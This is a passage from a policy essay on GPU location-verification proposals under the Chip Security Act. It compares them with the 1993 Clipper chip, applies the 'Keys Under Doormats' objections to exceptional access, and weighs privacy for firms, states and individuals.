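Critics of location checks often compare them to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the American government proposed in 1993 for telephones and similar devices and later abandoned. NVIDIA also cited the Clipper chip in its statement about kill switches.

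Each Clipper chip had its own identifier and its own key, and two government agencies each held half of the key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field. It contained the chip's 32-bit identifier, an encrypted copy of the key for that call and a 16-bit checksum. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family" key common to all Clipper chips. Officers who tapped the call used the family key to read the identifier, then gave it to the two agencies to get both halves of the chip's key. They could then recover the key for the call and listen to it.

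The agencies' keys exposed the conversation on a Clipper device. Anyone with the family key could also tell from the identifier which device was in use, even before either agency had released anything.

*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety's campaign group, CAIS Action Fund, argues that the comparison with Clipper fails because location software can't read what a chip is computing. That is correct, and it is the most important difference. Clipper was meant to let officials listen to calls, but a landmark server that times a chip's signature receives none of the data the chip is processing, such as a hospital's patient records.

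The reply doesn't address the identifier. A GPU with a named certificate exposes its identifier more than Clipper did, because anyone who receives the evidence can read the certificate, while reading Clipper's identifier required the family key. Monthly pseudonyms would remove most of this similarity to Clipper. An opening authority would bring it back, since it would have a secret that revealed the device behind any signature, much as the family key did. This would be a form of exceptional access, the usual term for a special way in for the authorities, but to identities instead of conversations.

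The CAIS Action Fund gives two other differences. The first is that Clipper needed new hardware and ping-based checks don't, which is true, but largely because NVIDIA has already put a unique key in every chip. The second is that Clipper was a classified programme with a secret algorithm, whereas the Act would create an open process run by companies, with unclassified reports to Congress. The June text does require unclassified reports, but it allows classified annexes.

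The assurance about content also depends on what the government asks for later. The original Senate bill required officials to study "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip was computing, and ways to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips. The June text mentions neither, but it still lets the commerce secretary study any other method that would prevent unauthorised use.

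### The objections in *Keys Under Doormats*

The best-known case against exceptional access is *Keys Under Doormats*, which Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) wrote when American and British officials were again asking for access to encrypted messages. Many of its 15 authors had analysed the dangers of Clipper-style systems in 1997. A magazine version (Neumann, 2015) briefly sets out the main objections.

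#### A concentrated target

Anyone who stole the authorities' keys would have the same access as the authorities. Neumann gives the example of the US Office of Personnel Management, where attackers obtained data belonging to many federal agencies that all relied on one insecure institution.

This applies to a chip register, but the damage would be smaller. A thief would learn who has which chips and where, but could not decrypt anything. That could still be serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could find the locations of chips in sensitive government, military and business systems. The June text exempts chips in the United States, so an American register need not include them, but it could include chips in allied countries' ministries. The register might also show which chips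 investigators suspected. Neumann mentions that Chinese agents broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn whom the Americans were watching, and a smuggler would have a similar reason to read the register.

The objection is stronger against an opening key. Secure messaging systems now delete each key after use, so a thief who breaks in today can't read yesterday's messages. A thief who stole an opening key could identify the chip behind every signature in any log, even one from years earlier.

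But an opening key would be easier to protect than a key to people's messages. Neumann points out that police want access to messages quickly, so nobody could keep those keys offline or divide them among several holders. An investigation of missing chips can usually wait a week, so five organisations could each hold a share of the opening key offline, with any three needed to use it. A register is harder to protect this way because someone has to update it every time a chip changes hands.

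#### Added complexity

New features can interact with old ones and create security flaws that are hard to find. Neumann worried that hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build access into their software, and that the features would be hard to test because police would use them in secret. A location check would involve only a few chip makers, and outsiders could test it openly. But a single flaw could affect every chip with the same firmware.

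This objection is stronger against the anonymous designs than against a register. A chip with a named certificate only needs to sign a nonce, which NVIDIA's GPUs can already do. Monthly pseudonyms would require the maker to add a new kind of signature and a way to revoke it, and region proofs would require even more new code. Regulators who care most about avoiding bugs might reasonably choose named certificates and protect privacy by limiting who can see the records.

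Neumann also recommends that anyone proposing such rules first publish concrete technical requirements, so that others can look for weaknesses and hidden drawbacks. The Chip Security Act leaves most of the requirements to the commerce secretary. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) calls ping-based checks the toughest of the Act's options. Until the secretary decides how these checks would work, nobody can test whether they reveal more information than necessary.

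#### Foreign governments' demands

Neumann thinks jurisdiction may be the greatest obstacle to exceptional access. If one country could demand the keys to people's messages, Britain, China and others would demand them too, and someone would have to decide which governments to trust.

The same could happen with a register. If the United States recorded every American chip in Malaysia, Malaysia could ask for its part of the record, and China could require its own chip makers to keep a similar register of the chips they export. The June text's flexibility for countries with their own data laws doesn't determine which governments could see the results.

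The question would come up again every time someone asked to use an opening key. Suppose an American court orders the authority to identify a chip and a Malaysian court forbids it. Splitting the key between the two countries would give each a veto. Both might accept that, but it would help little if one government were protecting the smugglers.

A monthly count is much easier to share. The regulator could tell every government in the region that 9,940 of 10,000 chips had responded, and no government could use that figure to find a particular chip.

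### Firms, states and persons

Location records are most dangerous when they are about people. Catarineu and colleagues give the example of a home, a workplace and a kindergarten. Each address alone reveals little, but together they may identify a parent and show where that person goes every day. A GPU in a data centre has no such routine, and hundreds of people may use it in a month. The June text also excludes chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, so it would not cover a gamer's graphics card.

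The other half of the proposed record, the "current end-user" of each chip, could still affect people. If officials took this to mean the cloud company, the record would contain few individuals, but if they took it to mean the company's tenants, it could include university researchers, journalists or anyone else who rented a GPU. Anonymous signatures would not protect those people, because their names would come from the cloud company's customer records, not the chip.

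Companies have more to lose from a register of chips. A competitor could use it to learn how much computing power a company has, where it is expanding and who supplies it. The CAIS Action Fund replies that chip makers already collect more revealing data from their customers, including power use and temperature. This is a fair answer to companies that send such data to NVIDIA without complaint, but it is less persuasive for a company that doesn't share this data. A government can also use the information in ways a supplier can't, such as to prosecute the company.

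Foreign states have a different worry, because a list of every large group of American chips in a country would be useful to American intelligence agencies and could help an enemy choose targets in a war. A government might accept a check that its chips are inside its borders but refuse to say which buildings they are in. Monthly pseudonyms wouldn't meet that concern, because the landmark would still receive 5,000 answers from one network address. A region proof like the one by Girish and colleagues would meet it if engineers could make the proof work on real networks.

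Hiding serial numbers therefore does fairly little for the firms and states that most want secrecy. It mainly prevents someone from following one chip over several years, through repairs, resales and moves between countries. That history has some commercial value, but an investigator would also need it to find out how a chip reached China.
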